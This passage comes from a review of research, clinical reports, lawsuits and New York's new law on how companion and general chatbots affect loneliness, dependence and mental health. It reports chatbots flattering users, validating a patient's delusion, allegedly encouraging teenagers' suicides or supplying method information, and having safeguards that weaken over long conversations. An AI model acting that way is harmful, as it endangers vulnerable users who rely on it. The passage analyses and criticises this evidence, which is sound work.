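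Rare, severe harm could still go unnoticed. If one person in a hundred got worse by one standard deviation and the rest did not change, the average would fall by only 0.01 standard deviations, well inside that interval. The result is strong evidence against a general decline in users' mental health within a month, but it provides almost no information about how often a chatbot contributes to a crisis.

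The topic of conversation had a small effect. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who debated policy. The emotional group ended up about level with people who had talked to the chatbot only once, while the policy group did slightly better, which suggests that the emotional conversations failed to help rather than did harm. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the time spent on them might have brought more benefit if people had used it differently. These comparisons with the single-session group are tentative because people were not randomly assigned between the two studies.

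The effects on belief were clearer. A month with a warm model moved participants towards thinking that it and AI systems in general are conscious, though most still thought that AI is not. A single session had no such effect. This may be the most direct experimental support for stopping chatbots from claiming feelings, since a false belief can matter even if wellbeing does not change.

### Memory, voice and choice of topic

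The trial by Kirk and colleagues gives little support to the idea that a chatbot's memory causes attachment, though many proposals assume it does and some laws restrict memory. They found no effect of memory on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the chatbot, or on their emotional and social health. With memory, participants rated the chatbot 3 points more like a friend and AI 4.5 points more conscious. They did notice the memory, and their average rating of whether the chatbot remembered them was 83.6 with it and 33.0 without.

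One reason may be that warmth already gives people the impression of being known. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with a warm model rated it 13 points higher for remembering them. In a three-week trial of sycophancy, Ibrahim and colleagues similarly found that people felt increasingly understood by a flattering chatbot, although the software erased the history after every conversation. Turning off memory might therefore protect privacy without weakening attachment much. Four weeks of short chats may also be too little time for memory to matter, so the result may not apply to a companion that can refer to two years of someone's life.

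*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, tested whether a human-sounding voice is more likely than text to create dependence. The 981 adult participants used ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They were randomly assigned to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

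After adjusting for time spent, the researchers found that people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent than people who typed. Dependence was lowest among people who used the expressive voice, but only 0.11 points lower than among those who typed, on a scale from 1 to 5. The benefits of voice shrank or disappeared among heavy users.

Adjusting for usage time is a problem because the expressive voice also kept people talking longer, for 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. If longer use itself makes people more dependent, the adjustment removes part of the voice's effect. The trial is fairly good evidence that an expressive voice lengthens conversations, but weaker evidence that it protects people from dependence.

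Fang and colleagues also found that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end of the trial, even after accounting for their starting scores. This result is a correlation, because the trial randomly assigned people to voice or text but did not assign whether they talked for one minute a day or 27. A bad month, for example, could make someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to the chatbot.

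Kirk and colleagues found that emotional topics increased reliance on the chatbot, whereas Fang and colleagues found slightly less dependence with personal topics. The different comparison groups explain much of this apparent disagreement. Fang and colleagues compared set personal questions, such as what someone was most grateful for, with a free choice of topic, which may have included many intimate conversations. Kirk and colleagues compared emotional topics with arguments about government policy. The trials' findings on how people felt afterwards are more alike. Personal topics went with slightly more loneliness in one trial and slightly worse emotional health in the other.

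### Effects on relationships with other people

Ibrahim and colleagues ran a series of experiments to test whether a chatbot could change what people expect of friends even if it left their mood unchanged. In one, 592 people discussed a personal problem with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot, then imagined raising it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to be understood than those who had used the neutral one, and felt more strongly that they had already talked enough. Both effects were small, at 0.18 and 0.26 standard deviations.

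The three-week trial followed 1,364 American adults in four groups. Participants in three of the groups had twelve conversations about personal decisions with a chatbot that affirmed them, stayed neutral or challenged them, depending on the group. The fourth group had no chatbot. The researchers chose topics where agreement could be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. They also removed leftover praise from the neutral chatbot's replies in a second step, so it was probably less flattering than an ordinary assistant.

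People with the sycophantic chatbot came closer than the neutral group to treating it as an equal of friends and family for advice. The gap between the two sources was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale. They were also less satisfied with their real-life social interactions, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, but they did not spend less time with other people. Their satisfaction seems to have been lower because other people compared less favourably with the chatbot, which they felt understood them almost as well. A further experiment with 1,099 people tested whether the chatbot had instead turned users against others by taking their side in quarrels, and found no increase in blame after a single conversation.

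These effects are small, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure. Several outcomes the researchers expected to change did not, including how much people felt others understood them and how open they were to being wrong. Emotional wellbeing was about the same with all three chatbots. But the effects were not concentrated among people with weak social ties, which suggests that a limit aimed only at isolated users would miss many of those affected.

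*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) tested a real companion app, Replika. For 21 days, 183 people either chatted with Replika or played word games for at least ten minutes a day. On average, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships, but with only about 90 people in each group, the study could easily have missed effects as small as those in the larger trials.

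Among the Replika users, Guingrich and Graziano did find that those who wanted company more tended to see the chatbot as more human, and that those who saw it as more human reported a greater impact on their relationships. The main measure of impact ignored direction, so a person who said that Replika had greatly helped a friendship scored the same as someone who said that it had greatly damaged one. The result therefore identifies who may be most affected, but doesn't show whether the effect is good. It also comes from differences between users that were not randomly assigned.

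The newest trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), blocked 625 American ChatGPT users from more than thirty AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. People who abstained for two weeks became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than those who abstained for a day. They also met more people in person and felt better supported. Their emotional state and general wellbeing did not change.

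Few of these people used ChatGPT as a companion. More than 84% used it mostly for productivity, and only 3.2% of their conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection. The most likely explanation is that they had been asking a chatbot for help they would otherwise have asked a colleague or friend for. About 8% of the written answers from the abstaining group mentioned going back to people for such help. If that is right, even an assistant with no emotional warmth could reduce human contact, and banning emotional language would not prevent it.

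Participants knew whether they were abstaining, and some may have expected to become more sociable. They had also agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people most attached to it. Zhao and colleagues found that the reduction in loneliness lasted at least two weeks after access returned, but 76% of the two-week group answered that survey, compared with 66% of the one-day group. The respondents in the two groups may no longer have been comparable, so the lasting effect is less certain than the immediate one.

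### Why some studies find less loneliness and others do not

The best-known evidence of benefit is *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), by most of the team behind the farewell experiments. Participants rated how lonely they felt before and after 15 minutes of one activity. Loneliness scores fell from 33.5 to 26.8 among people who talked to a chatbot, from 38.4 to 31.3 among those who talked to another person, and from 31.9 to 28.8 among those who watched YouTube. Scores rose from 41.2 to 46.1 among those who did nothing.

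The researchers recruited 601 people but removed about half for failing a comprehension question that many seem to have found confusing. They also removed people in one group who realised that their supposedly human partner was a chatbot. That left small groups of 32 to 58 people per activity. The results held when the researchers put back those who had failed the question, which makes the fall in loneliness more credible. The claim that a chatbot works as well as a person is weaker, because groups of 54 and 46 people are too small to rule out a considerable difference, and the human partner was a stranger doing the same paid study.

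In a week-long daily study, participants again felt less lonely after talking with a chatbot. In his later review, De Freitas calls this relief temporary because it recurred each day but did not build up.

*A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025), a two-week study at the University of British Columbia (UBC), compared three daily activities among 296 first-semester university students: texting a supportive chatbot called Sam, texting a randomly chosen fellow student, or writing a one-sentence journal entry. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, according to UBC Psychology's account, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. Texting Sam was no better than journaling at reducing loneliness. Students did report less negative mood after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal, and Sam expressed more empathy than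 the human partners did.

Li suspects that people also need to give support, which a chatbot cannot really receive. But the human partner had other advantages. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, notes that the student pairs met briefly in person before they began, and a third exchanged contact details at the end. A fellow student can also invite someone to a party. Most participants were not very lonely at the start, so Sam had little loneliness to reduce. De Freitas adds that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations, although the memory result from Kirk and colleagues suggests that this may not have mattered much.

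The main trials differ in what they compared, and for how long:

| Trial | Participants | Length | Comparison | Loneliness or wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 227 online workers after exclusions | 15 minutes | Human stranger, YouTube, doing nothing | Less lonely straight afterwards |
| Li | 296 new students | 2 weeks | Human peer, journal | No less lonely than with a journal |
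| Zhao and colleagues | 625 ChatGPT users | 2 weeks | One day without AI instead of two weeks | Less lonely without AI; wellbeing unchanged |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults | 3 weeks | Word games | No clear difference |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 US adults | 3 weeks | Neutral or challenging chatbot, no chatbot | Less satisfied socially than with a neutral chatbot; similar wellbeing across chatbots |
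| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults | 4 weeks | Other versions of ChatGPT | Slightly less lonely in all groups, cause unknown |
| Kirk and colleagues | 1,996 UK adults | 4 weeks | Colder versions of the same model | No effect of warmth |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in when researchers take their measurements. Suppose someone's loneliness score is 40 every evening before a chat and 33 after it. A researcher who measures before and after each chat will correctly find a fall of 7 points, while one who measures before the chat on the first and last evenings of the month will correctly find no change. Li told the technology news site 404 Media that people do feel better if researchers ask them immediately after an interaction.

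The size of the benefit depends on the comparison group as well as the timing. In the 15-minute experiment, the chatbot group's loneliness fell by almost 7 points. The benefit was nearly 12 points compared with doing nothing, which made people lonelier, but less than 4 compared with YouTube and about zero compared with a human stranger. The choice of comparison may also explain the result of a six-week study that De Freitas cites, in which a wellness-oriented companion improved students' wellbeing and reduced their loneliness relative to a group that received no intervention.

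Reviews that pool earlier studies are inconclusive. *Digital bridges to social connection* combined two studies of conversational robots and found an average effect on loneliness close to zero, with a margin of error wide enough to include substantial benefit or harm. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* found stronger evidence of short-term relief from structured therapy chatbots, which deliver specific exercises, than from companion chatbots. Results for therapy chatbots do not readily apply to an app that offers friendship.

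Feeling less lonely for an hour each night still has some value, even if the monthly questionnaire does not detect it, provided that the hour does not replace a call to a friend. Whether it does probably depends on the person. Elizabeth Dunn, the student trial's senior author, told UBC Psychology that companions might help more isolated people, such as some elderly adults, who have fewer chances to meet others than students do.

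These trials largely leave out the people the debate is most concerned about. None of the seven in the table recruited schoolchildren, and none selected people because they were already attached to a companion or in a mental health crisis. Researchers also supervised the conversations more closely than most companies would. Kirk and colleagues gave every participant a button that ended the session and alerted the team, and participants used it only for technical faults. That is reassuring about talking to a supervised chatbot for ten minutes a day, but it doesn't show what happens when a vulnerable teenager talks to a chatbot for hours.

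## What do long-term studies, clinical reports and court cases add?

Long-term surveys, medical records and lawsuits cover people the trials left out, including teenagers, psychiatric patients and users who died. But they have no randomly assigned comparison group, so a researcher studying a lonely heavy user, or a clinician treating a deluded one, has to judge what would have happened to that person without the chatbot.

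### A year on Character.AI

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51% described their characters in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Those who chose companionship reported lower well-being than other users, especially if they used the app intensively or confided a lot in it. Among users overall, heavy use was associated with higher well-being. People with fewer friends and relatives to turn to were more likely to seek companionship, so some of the unhappiness probably existed before they used the app.

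*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up survey that the same team ran about a year after the first. Of the 1,182 people who answered the first survey, 439 answered the second. The researchers measured how intensively people used the app, how much they used it for companionship, and how much they confided in it.

App use at the start did not directly predict well-being a year later. The estimates for the three measures were −0.03 or −0.04 standard deviations, and none was clearly different from zero. The researchers did find an indirect link. People who used the app more at the start tended to use it more a year later, and those with higher use at that point had lower well-being. Multiplying these two steps gives an indirect link of between −0.02 and −0.03 standard deviations, which is too small for any individual to notice.

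Zhang and colleagues' figures suggest that less time with other people explains part of the link between continued use and lower well-being, but they don't show that it is the main explanation, as the researchers conclude. People whose use was one standard deviation more intense at the second survey spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person, and each additional standard deviation of time in person was associated with well-being about 0.14 higher. Multiplying the two gives −0.02, the part of the association that time in person explained. After the researchers accounted for time in person, an association of −0.06 remained, which was not statistically significant but was more than twice as large as the explained part.

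The order of events is also uncertain. The researchers asked about time spent with people in person only in the second survey, when they also asked about current chatbot use and well-being. Suppose Dana moves to a new city six months after the first survey, loses touch with friends, becomes unhappy and starts talking to a chatbot every night. The second survey would show more chatbot use, less time with people and lower well-being, all caused by the move. Adjusting for Dana's well-being in the first survey would not help, because the move came later.

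One of the team's checks leaves this explanation open. They estimated people's use between the surveys by combining the two measurements, and the link with well-being weakened as they gave more weight to the earlier measurement. This would be expected if unhappy people turn to chatbots, but it would also happen if only recent use matters.

The study lost 62.9% of its participants, mostly because they had left the online panel that recruited them. Those who came back had been less happy at the start and had used the app less intensively. Zhang and colleagues corrected for the differences they had measured but could not correct for unmeasured ones, such as a crisis that made someone stop answering surveys.

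About a quarter of those who returned (108 people) had stopped using Character.AI. People who had used it mainly for companionship were no less likely to have stopped than other users, which counts against the idea that companion users in general cannot leave. The study's findings are consistent with those of the month-long trials, which also found little average effect on well-being, and are a reason to measure time spent with other people in longer trials.

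### What teenagers describe and what parents notice

Both Character.AI samples consisted entirely of adults. For teenagers, the most detailed evidence comes from what they write on the public discussion site Reddit. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* draws on 3,930 posts about companion chatbots. The teenagers describe comfort when nobody else is awake, a place to try out an identity, and practice for difficult conversations. They also describe lost sleep and schoolwork, and guilt towards a character they know is artificial. Many describe both comfort and dependence in the same relationship.

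The study cannot show how common either experience is. Its researchers searched for posts about overreliance, gave extra weight to those that combined attachment with distress, and used software to extract quotations, giving priority to dependence and difficulty stopping. They also used software to infer which writers were aged 13 to 17. In a test on 1,000 posts, 95% of the posts it classified as teenage were by writers of that age, but it missed about a quarter of the teenagers' posts.

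Berkane, Bischops and colleagues (2026) avoided some of this selection in *What Parents Can See* by using general forums for teenagers and for parents. They found 1,628 posts about young people's use of AI companions. After checking a language model's reliability against human readers, they used it to sort the posts by theme.

| Theme | Teenagers' posts | Parents' posts |
|---|---|---|
| Use for emotional support or advice | 31% | 19% |
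| Romantic or sexual use | 25% | 36% |
| Emotional support as a benefit | 27% | 5% |
| Attachment or dependence as a risk | 19% | 16% |
| Sexual or age-inappropriate content as a risk | 6% | 47% |

Teenagers also wrote about role play, collaborative fiction and practising social skills. Berkane and colleagues attribute the differences to what parents can see. Parents can notice hours of late-night use, or a sexual message when they read the log, but they would not notice a teenager complaining to a chatbot about a fight with a friend. Parents mostly wrote about restricting use (39%) or supervising it (37%), and only 3% described using a companion with their child.

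The parents' figures rest on 139 posts, so 5% is about seven people. Parents who post for advice have usually found something alarming, and the teenagers who post are not their children. Still, the comparison suggests that a law based on parents' complaints would concentrate on sexual content and could overlook emotional reliance, the risk teenagers name most often. Berkane and colleagues add that age gates and content filters cannot catch such reliance. An effective minimum age would prevent some of it, but would also take away the comfort and fiction that chatbots provide.

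### Users who credit a chatbot with keeping them alive

The strongest claim of benefit comes from a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika. In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024) report that 3% of the students, about 30 people, said Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts. Zhang and colleagues cite the survey as evidence that chatbots can contribute to suicide prevention.

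Those accounts deserve weight, because a person who was close to suicide has some knowledge of what helped, but they do not show how many deaths Replika prevented. Suicidal crises often pass, and the survey had no comparison group to show how many of the 30 would have recovered anyway. The respondents had also kept using the app, so the survey probably missed people whom it had disappointed or made worse, and it could not include anyone who had died. Lawsuits have the opposite bias, because they leave out suicides that a chatbot may have prevented.

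The students also used an older and much less capable model. Their accounts show that a companion can matter to someone in crisis, which is relevant to any plan to withdraw a companion suddenly. But they provide little evidence about how safely a current model handles the same conversation.

### Delusions in clinical records

Psychiatrists have begun to publish cases in which a chatbot seems to have contributed to a delusion, a false belief that evidence does not shift. In *"You're Not Crazy"* (2025), Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues describe a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. They read her chat logs and found that the chatbot had validated and encouraged the belief, and had at one point reassured her that she was not crazy. She recovered in hospital on antipsychotic medication. Three months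 later, after she had stopped the medication and gone back to long chatbot sessions, the psychosis returned.

The logs are better evidence than a patient's recollection, and they show a chatbot reinforcing the woman's delusion. But she might have become psychotic without the chatbot. She was taking prescription stimulants and had slept very little before the first episode, and both can contribute to psychosis. She had also restarted the stimulants before the relapse.

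For *Potentially Harmful Consequences of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbot Use Among Patients With Mental Illness* (2026), the Danish team of Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients across a whole psychiatric service for mentions of chatbots. They identified 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed them. Worsened delusions were the most common problem, and some notes concerned suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

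That is about 7 patients in 10,000, but the figure is not a rate of harm. Clinicians do not routinely ask about chatbots, and for much of the period most people did not yet use them, so the search surely missed cases. But a note that a patient discussed a delusion with ChatGPT does not mean that ChatGPT made it worse. People with psychosis have long built delusions around the technology of their time, including radio and television. Unlike these, a chatbot answers, and an answer that agrees may strengthen the belief. This mechanism is plausible and fits the evidence that tuning can make models sycophantic, but nobody has measured how many new cases of psychosis it causes.

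Lawyers have made a stronger claim than the clinicians. In the petition for the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), which joined a group of lawsuits against OpenAI, they wrote that chatbots "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users". This is one side's allegation, and the published cases do not yet prove it.

### What OpenAI's percentages measure

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that in a given week, 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The petition in the California cases gives OpenAI's count of weekly users in August 2025 as more than 700 million. At 700 million users, those percentages would be about 490,000 people with possible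 signs of psychosis or mania and just over a million in each of the other two groups. The groups overlap, so the numbers should not be added together.

These numbers are large, but they include people who would have been in trouble without ChatGPT, so they can't be used to count the people it harmed. Suppose 15 of 10,000 users show signs of suicidal planning in a week. If 15 would have been planning suicide anyway, the chatbot caused none of the cases. If 10 would have been, it caused five, and if 20 would have been, it prevented five. OpenAI's share is 0.15% in all three situations. Many people reach a crisis without any chatbot. About 5% of American adults report serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, according to the US government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health.

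The shares can also miss harm, because a user might never mention suicide to ChatGPT, or might grow isolated without showing any sign that OpenAI's software detects. Estimates of attachment depend especially heavily on the definition used. OpenAI looked for signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations, and found them in 0.15% of weekly users. Kirk and colleagues used a much looser definition when they classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, so the two figures do not contradict each other.

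A more useful number for judging a limit would be how often the chatbot responds badly to people in crisis. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it said the model gave over 25% fewer "non-ideal" responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o, according to the Daily Journal. Without the starting rate, a reader cannot tell whether the rate fell from 4% to 3% or from 40% to 30%.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

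Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024. For months he had confided in a Character.AI chatbot that played Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. According to court documents described in ABA Journal's *Just like a bad suitor, AI personalities can be dangerous*, he discussed his suicidal thoughts with the chatbot, and it encouraged his efforts to die. In the last exchange quoted in the complaint, Sewell wrote about coming home to the character, and it urged him to.

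His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google in October 2024, alleging that his long and intimate conversations with Character.AI's chatbots led to his death. The judge let most of the claims proceed, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether the law would then offer a remedy, so the ruling did not determine why Sewell died.

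No court is now likely to decide the question. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI told the court that they had agreed to settle on undisclosed terms. The agreement is not an admission, because companies settle not only when they expect to lose but also when a trial would be too expensive or too damaging to their reputation. In October 2026, Character.AI entered bankruptcy and put itself up for sale, citing legal and regulatory difficulties among others (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Bankruptcy normally pauses any remaining suits against a company.

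### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, used ChatGPT for schoolwork and for interests such as music and Japanese comics, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT pulled teen into a ‘dark and hopeless place’* (2025). He died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, are suing OpenAI and Sam Altman in *Raine v. OpenAI*.

Adam's family alleges that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and isolated him from the people close to him. Fortune (2025) reports that they also allege OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, because the company put engagement and session length ahead of safety. The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* adds that self-harm flags on Adam's account increased tenfold and that ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times more than Adam did. The organisation advised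 the family's lawyers, so it is not a neutral source. The count of mentions is also hard to interpret, because a chatbot uses the word each time it recommends a suicide hotline.

In a blog post responding to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can "degrade" in long exchanges. It said the chatbot might recommend a hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks the company's rules. OpenAI was describing ChatGPT in general and did not say that this explained Adam's death.

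OpenAI disputes the parents' account. In its reply to the court, filed in November 2025, it denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said that the original complaint contained selected parts of his chats that needed more context, and that its reply included "difficult facts about Adam's mental health and life circumstances". Both sides' accounts could be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend help 100 times and still give dangerous information in between, and that information can be more dangerous to a teenager who has had suicidal thoughts before.

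The court has made no finding on any of this. In February 2026, a judge grouped the case with 11 others against OpenAI and paused them all until a judge was assigned to the group. OpenAI had supported the grouping, which the Raines opposed. The group was still growing that October, when lawyers at the advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law expected their newest cases to join it, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

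### The wider litigation

The plaintiffs who asked for the grouping blame several features of emotionally engaging design: a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, sycophancy, prompts that keep a conversation going, and constant availability. Some of the newer suits concern other deaths, including a 15-year-old's, according to Tech Justice Law (2026). In another, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, as Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports.

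Two cases involve harm to someone other than the user. A man killed his mother and then himself, and both estates blame ChatGPT. In another procedural ruling, in April 2026, a federal judge let the son's estate continue its suit, doubting that the mother's case in the state courts would settle the same questions, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025).

On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed their own suits against OpenAI, and Florida had filed one in June. Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe, and that they also cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that the company tried to make users dependent. A win on the main charge would show that OpenAI misled the public, but not that a chatbot's warm manner injured anyone.

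The number of suits is weak evidence in itself. The eight states' suits share the same lawyers and much of their text, and a few firms brought many of the private cases. Similar accounts of conversations from several plaintiffs would be more informative if each plaintiff had given theirs before hearing of the others.

### Which behaviour did the damage?

The conversations in these cases differ, so a design limit that would have changed one might have done nothing in another. News reports often describe all of the cases as examples of people growing too close to a chatbot.

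| Case | Behaviour that seems most important | Limit that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Sewell Setzer (alleged) | Romantic role play that continued through a crisis | No romantic personas for minors; crisis detection that also works within fiction |
| Adam Raine (alleged) | Information about methods; conversations that continued after repeated warnings | A ban on such content; ending flagged conversations or passing them to a person |
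| Woman who believed she could reach her dead brother (documented in chat logs) | Sycophantic agreement with a false belief | Training and testing models to question delusions |
| Man with bipolar disorder (alleged) | Agreement with delusions; encouragement of self-harm | Both of the above: less sycophancy and better crisis handling |

Warmth is most central in Sewell's case. The character's last message contained no dangerous information, and a filter that checked it alone would have classified it as an affectionate line in a love story. It was dangerous because of what Sewell had written earlier. A ban on romantic personas for minors would have prevented the exchange, but a system that kept a record of his suicidal thoughts and ended the role-play might have prevented it too. Some proposals recommend switching off memory to reduce attachment, which could make this protection harder to provide.

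If his parents' account of Adam's case is right, the information ChatGPT supplied and its failure to stop were more direct dangers than its warmth. A cold, formal chatbot that supplied the same information would still have been dangerous, and a rule against claiming feelings would not have blocked that information. Warmth may have contributed earlier, by making Adam more willing to confide in ChatGPT than in his family and so lengthening the conversations in which its safeguards weakened. If so, a limit on length or an automatic handover to a person could have helped even without a change in tone.

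The woman's delusion depended mainly on the chatbot's agreement. A chatbot could have been kind about her grief without confirming that her brother was speaking to her. Warmth and agreement can be hard to separate in practice, since warmth reduced accuracy most with sad users in the experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues. But a developer who removed only the warmth would have left the agreement, which was more dangerous.

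These judgements rest largely on excerpts that one side chose. The lawyers in the California cases expect to review terabytes of stored data, which could include complete conversations and the company's internal warnings. With those records, a court could check when a crisis first became visible, what the system detected and what the chatbot wrote next.

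## What do laws now forbid or require?

The chatbot laws in force at the end of 2026 mostly require companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine and to respond when someone mentions suicide. Newer rules also restrict how a chatbot behaves, including whether it may claim to have feelings, flatter users, bring up what they confided earlier or press them to keep talking. China has had such rules since 15 July 2026. New York's take effect on 1 January 2027 and most of California's on 1 July 2027, while the European Union has only a proposal. Most of these restrictions aim to protect minors, but a company that does not check its users' ages may have to apply them to adults too.

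### New York's twelve forbidden features

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) into law on 28 October 2026. The act covers any generative AI system that people can write or speak to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". The act's term for such a system is "covered AI companion", but the definition does not require companionship, so it fits ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as well as Replika.

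An operator, meaning the company that provides the chatbot, may not offer minors any of twelve "unsafe" features:

| Part | What the chatbot may not do |
|---|---|
| (a) | Suggest that it is a person or character, real or fictional, who is human, alive or feels human emotions |
| (b) | State or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or is an authority figure |
| (c) | Present output as its own opinion, or make emotional appeals, even if the user asks |
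| (d) | Flatter the user or behave sycophantically |
| (e) | Ask about or comment on the user's emotions beyond a direct response to what the user wrote |
| (f) | Use health or personal information from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours ago |
| (g) | Deceive minors about being a machine without feelings |
| (h) | Simulate companionship or deceive minors in other ways that the attorney general lists in regulations |
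| (i) | Promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse |
| (j) | Encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help from professionals and suitable adults |
| (k) | Optimise engagement in a way that overrides its safety guardrails |
| (l) | Produce or facilitate sexually explicit material |

Some of these restrictions cover more than artificial friends. Part (a) includes fictional characters, so it would have covered the *Game of Thrones* role play in Sewell Setzer's case, but it also seems to cover a history exercise in which the chatbot speaks as Abraham Lincoln. Part (b) could apply to a tutoring program that presents itself as the pupil's teacher. Under part (c), a chatbot could give a teenager reasons for and against each of two essay titles, but could not say which it preferred.

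Part (k) forbids optimising for engagement only where this overrides safety guardrails. The act sets no time limits and does not mention notifications or rewards for daily use. New York has therefore restricted engagement-maximising behaviour much less tightly than relationship-seeking behaviour. A counter that resets when a 15-year-old skips a day would probably remain lawful, but a chatbot could not tell the same user "I enjoyed our chat".

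The act defines neither flattery nor sycophancy. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum, said it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins", according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). The attorney general can issue regulations that settle some of these questions.

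### What the twelve-hour limit covers

Part (f) bars a chatbot from using personal information that is either more than twelve hours old or from any previous session, however recent. Suppose a 15-year-old mentions a panic attack, closes the app and reopens it thirty minutes later. If that starts a new session, the chatbot may not refer to the panic attack. The twelve-hour limit matters mainly within one very long session. The act does not define "session", so this limit probably also stops an operator from avoiding the rule by never closing one.

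The rule covers physical as well as mental health, and "matters personal to the user". An assistant suggesting a recipe could not use a nut allergy that a teenager mentioned last week, but it could presumably remember that the teenager prefers short paragraphs.

Hochul said at the signing that chatbots would no longer be able to keep sensitive information about a minor's health, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Part (f) bars a chatbot from using the information but does not require the company to delete it. The act's only deletion rule applies to data that companies collect to check ages.

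Part (f) also has no exception for safety. If a teenager writes about suicide one night, it seems to prevent the chatbot from asking about it the next morning. An older New York law, which the new act leaves in place, requires companies to detect suicidal statements and refer users to help. Companies can do that without using old information by checking each message as it arrives, but tracking warning signs over several days would be hard to reconcile with part (f).

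### Why an unchecked adult gets the restricted version

News reports mostly describe the act as a ban on certain behaviour towards children. The main prohibition is broader. An operator may provide the twelve features only if it meets two conditions:

1. The user is not a "covered minor", which the act defines as someone the operator actually knows to be under 18.
2. The operator has used a permitted method to determine that the user is not a covered minor.

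If the act had only the first condition, an operator could avoid it by never asking anyone's age. The second condition prevents this, and also applies the act to every adult whose age the operator has not checked.

| User | Condition 1 met? | Condition 2 met? | May the operator provide the features? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult who has passed an age check | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adult whose age is unchecked | Yes | No | No |
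| 15-year-old whose age is unchecked | Yes, because the operator does not know | No | No |
| 15-year-old whom the operator knows to be 15 | No | No | No |
| 15-year-old whom a permitted check mistook for an adult | Yes | Yes | Apparently yes |

LaCasse writes that the law will require providers to verify their users. An operator could instead give everyone the restricted version without checking anyone. For a general-purpose assistant, that would mean removing memory of personal matters for adults too, so most large companies will probably prefer to check ages.

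Until the attorney general's rules on age checks are in effect, operators may use any "reasonable" method that guards against evasion and keeps little data. They may rely on a ticked box only when users say they are minors. Operators must offer more than one method, including at least one that either does not depend on government identification or lets the user stay anonymous to the operator. They must delete the information from the age check as soon as they have tried to determine the user's age, unless another law requires them to keep it.

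### Exemptions and penalties in New York

The act exempts chatbots used only for customer service, and tools that provide only research help, technical help or efficiency improvements, as long as they cannot respond on other topics. A shop's assistant that can discuss only orders and refunds is exempt, but a coding assistant that will also talk about a user's break-up is not, even if nobody designed it to do that. Systems that businesses use internally are exempt whatever topics they can discuss.

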